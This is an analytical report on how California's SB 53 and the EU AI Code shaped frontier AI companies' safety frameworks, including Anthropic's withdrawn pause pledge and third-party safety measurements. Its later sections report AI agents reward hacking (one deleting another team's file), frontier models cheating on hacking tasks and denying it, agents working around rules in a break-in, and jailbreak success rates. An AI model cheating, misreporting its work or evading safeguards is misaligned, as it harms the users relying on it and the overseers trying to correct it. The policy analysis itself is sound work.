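Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The laws therefore don't explain why the frameworks exist, but they may have changed what is in them.

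The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of the additions match the legal texts closely. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU Code, and internal use of models, one of the ten matters in California's law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses the Code's four risks as its categories.

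This is good evidence that the laws influenced the documents, although Williams and Freund note that companies' early frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

The comparison with other companies supports the same conclusion. The index found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised one in Seoul in 2024, along with Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Chinese companies probably fall outside California's law, because the only models known to exceed its compute threshold in May 2026 were American.

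The case of Mistral, a French company, is harder to explain because Mistral signed the whole EU Code. The Code may not require a framework for Mistral's models, or the AI Office may have one that the raters never saw.

The table sets out what the five companies added and what the institute's reviewers still criticised. The grades are for safety frameworks alone.

| Company | Notable additions | Remaining weaknesses | Grade |
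|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI models, regular public risk reports | Thresholds not expressed in numbers, pause pledge withdrawn | B− |
| OpenAI | Risk tiers in four categories | Thresholds hard to measure, leaders can overrule the safety advisory group | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation, misalignment, internal use | Unclear who can stop a release against executives' wishes, no independent audit | C |
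| Meta | More detail on risks and how harm could happen | Thresholds hard to measure, no way to audit the framework | C− |
| xAI | A fuller text | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision | D |

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged the results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

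These grades are limited evidence about the law. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public and before the AI Office could enforce anything. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. A company that answers the survey may also score better because the experts know more about it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered for the first time in the previous edition, so disclosure could explain part of any later change in the scores.

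Signing the EU Code evidently didn't guarantee better practice. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking, while xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. Two companies are weak evidence, though, and the AI Act applies to both whether they sign or not.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge

Anthropic made the most disputed change to any framework on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The new version dropped the old policy's implied commitment to stop developing and releasing models if the company could not keep their risks acceptable. The table is based on Williams and Freund's comparison.

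| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied pause if safeguards were inadequate, with an escape clause | No pledge to pause |
| Future safeguards | Levels of safeguards set out for two steps beyond current abilities | Safeguards set out for the next step only |
| Weight security | Protection against state-backed thieves required at a later level | Current protection kept, protection against states only recommended for the whole industry |
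| Automated AI research | A case that risks were acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, two years of progress in one, and no promise of such a case |
| Harms | Included nuclear and radiological weapons, with hacking under assessment | All three removed, sabotage by AI models added |

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

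Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could achieve the highest level of security alone.

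Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the policy's design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argued that rigid commitments can push staff to satisfy the letter of a rule they think unreasonable. He also denied that the prospect of weak regulation had prompted the revision, since that prospect was already familiar. The company's statement to Business Insider, as relayed by Firstpost, nevertheless cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both explanations can be true, but better regulation would help only with the competition. A badly designed threshold would still be bad if every company had to follow it.

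Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had gone back on its commitments, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

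Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that keeping the pledge would have tempted it to use the escape clause and argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adding anything in return. They also say that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

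The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies cited what competitors might do.

Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so the risk of a penalty might have played a part. A company has good reason to avoid precise promises once a state can enforce them. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began before Governor Newsom signed the law. Neither he nor Anthropic mentions penalties among the reasons, although a company would be unlikely to disclose that one. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the cost of halting development.

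Anthropic also calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it addresses the requirements of California, New York and the EU in other publications, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. If a court accepted that separation, California could not have penalised Anthropic for breaking the pause pledge even while the pledge stood. The risk of enforcement therefore probably didn't cause Anthropic to drop the pledge, but the law did nothing to prevent it either. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to statements in the voluntary policy.

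The law preserves some of what Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks, so the framework the law requires from the company must address harms that the voluntary policy no longer lists. Williams and Freund describe a scenario in which Anthropic publishes a report finding the risk unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. Anthropic would struggle to reconcile such a report with the EU Code's test of acceptable risk.

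### New routines

Anthropic's new policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Williams and Freund find the contents broadly consistent with the summaries that large developers send California every quarter and with the reports the EU Code requires. That resemblance suggests the law helped shape the routine, but Anthropic traces the idea to a report on its safeguards from May 2025, four months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic also publishes reports that California would let it keep confidential.

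An outside party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy requires outside review of the risk reports themselves only when a model is above a very high level of ability and Anthropic has heavily redacted its report. The company says it is already piloting such reviews.

OpenAI's review of risks from internal use seems to have lagged behind the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house. In recommendations based on evidence up to June 2026, five months after the act took effect, the Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to evaluate those risks before broad internal use "rather than after".

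The largest changes in how companies release models came from the federal government, though no federal statute required them. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, CSIS reports. *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government asked for time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The White House accord has since added external auditors. An alarming model and pressure from officials explain these steps better than SB 53 does, since the act requires neither government testing nor an audit.

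### How much the safeguards stop

The best-documented case of a framework improving a model's protection predates the laws. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very similar to its framework.

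The policy worked by making many departments cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the production systems and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and persuaded partner companies that offered Claude to run the same classifiers. A written goal, with an executive responsible for it, gave busy teams a reason to do this. Karnofsky worked on the policy he describes, but he is frank about its failures and says he is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort.

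Organizations other than the developers now measure the newest models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file another team was still using.

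| Model | Developer | EU Code | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Signed in full | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Signed in full | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Signed in full | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Signed in full | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Safety chapter only | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Signed in full | 62.8% |

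All four developers also fall under California's law, yet their models' results range from under 1% to more than 60%. Google's two models alone cover most of that range, even though the company has one framework and one set of legal duties. How each developer trained each model must matter far more than which laws apply to it. Every score might still have been worse without the laws, but none of them sets a maximum rate of cheating, so a developer could report any of these figures without breaking the law.

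The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The error margins are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

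A low score on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a model is safe in general. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The gaps are narrower, but still important, for safeguards against weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be:

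GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − 0.986^20 ≈ 25%

Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − 0.943^20 ≈ 69%

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies can suspend their accounts. Even so, a difference that looks small in a model's documentation could matter a great deal to a persistent attacker. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found wide differences when it tested the safeguards of four companies' models with identical attacks.

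A model's safeguards can change after release without the developer publishing a new document. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly gives models a set of 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores stayed flat from early October to early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That may well have been an improvement, since it made the model more useful to biologists, but a report from the day of release would have misled readers about how the model behaved. California requires a new report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

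### Safeguards where the law asked for little

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still 48 percentage points above its predecessor's 33%.

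China's rules concentrate on political content and state security, so they gave Moonshot little reason to filter material on hacking. Beijing proposed its new export controls only a week before the release, too late to affect the training data. The EU's duties might have played some part, because they apply to open-weight models with systemic risk that a company places on the European market. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot planned to publish the weights, after which it could no longer rely on filters or account bans. It published them on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

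Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is another voluntary measure. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Neither the state laws nor the EU Code specifically requires a shutdown mechanism. Microsoft published the draft two months after the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents had done almost exactly what the draft forbids, so the incident is a likelier influence than any statute. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

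### Whether the law sets a floor

The law does explain changes in the documents developers publish, since every large developer in California now needs a published framework. But the minimum requirements are close to what the leading companies were already doing because, as CSIS found, the bills that became law mirrored industry practice. They go beyond what companies proposed in at least one respect, by covering the security of model weights, which Anthropic's own proposal for legislation left out.

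The legal minimum is also lower than some of the promises companies used to make. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. No state law has replaced the pledge to pause, and the EU's version depends on what the AI Office will accept.

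The measurements show little sign of a minimum level of actual protection. xAI could meet the duty to publish a framework even though the reviewers judged that the framework's thresholds did not bind its release decisions. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. A law could adopt a similar standard, but it would need updating as attackers found ways past those defences.

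### Whether it freezes existing practice

So far, the frameworks show little sign that companies stop improving once a law has approved what they do, as critics of early regulation fear they will. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between February and May 2026, and the other leading developers added new risks to theirs. Companies added categories of harm but also removed pledges to pause. The structure of the frameworks may be harder to change than their contents, because every large developer in California now has to cover the same ten matters.

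Anthropic's experience shows how a precise commitment can hold back better work even when no law requires it. To meet its third security level, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems at once, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected against many kinds of attack. A statute naming the same measures would have had the same effect on every developer and taken much longer to correct.

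### Whether it moves effort into paperwork

The laws have led developers to produce more documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one framework for their own purposes and another to meet legal requirements. The Future of Life Institute says companies' frameworks "have weak teeth".

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a related criticism of SB 53, giving it two points out of five for accountability. It argues that the act relies on whistleblowers and incident reports but lacks the institutions needed to investigate what they reveal or trace a harm to the people responsible. That is a little harsh, because the act also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. However, as ARI points out, California has no systematic way to discover such a breach.

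To show that paperwork has displaced safety work, critics would need evidence that companies moved people or money out of safety work and into paperwork. Karnofsky comes closest to providing it, warning that demanding policies can divert safety-minded staff from more important tasks, but he is writing about a voluntary policy. The paperwork has also had some use. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out its risk tiers only because the company had promised them in a published framework.
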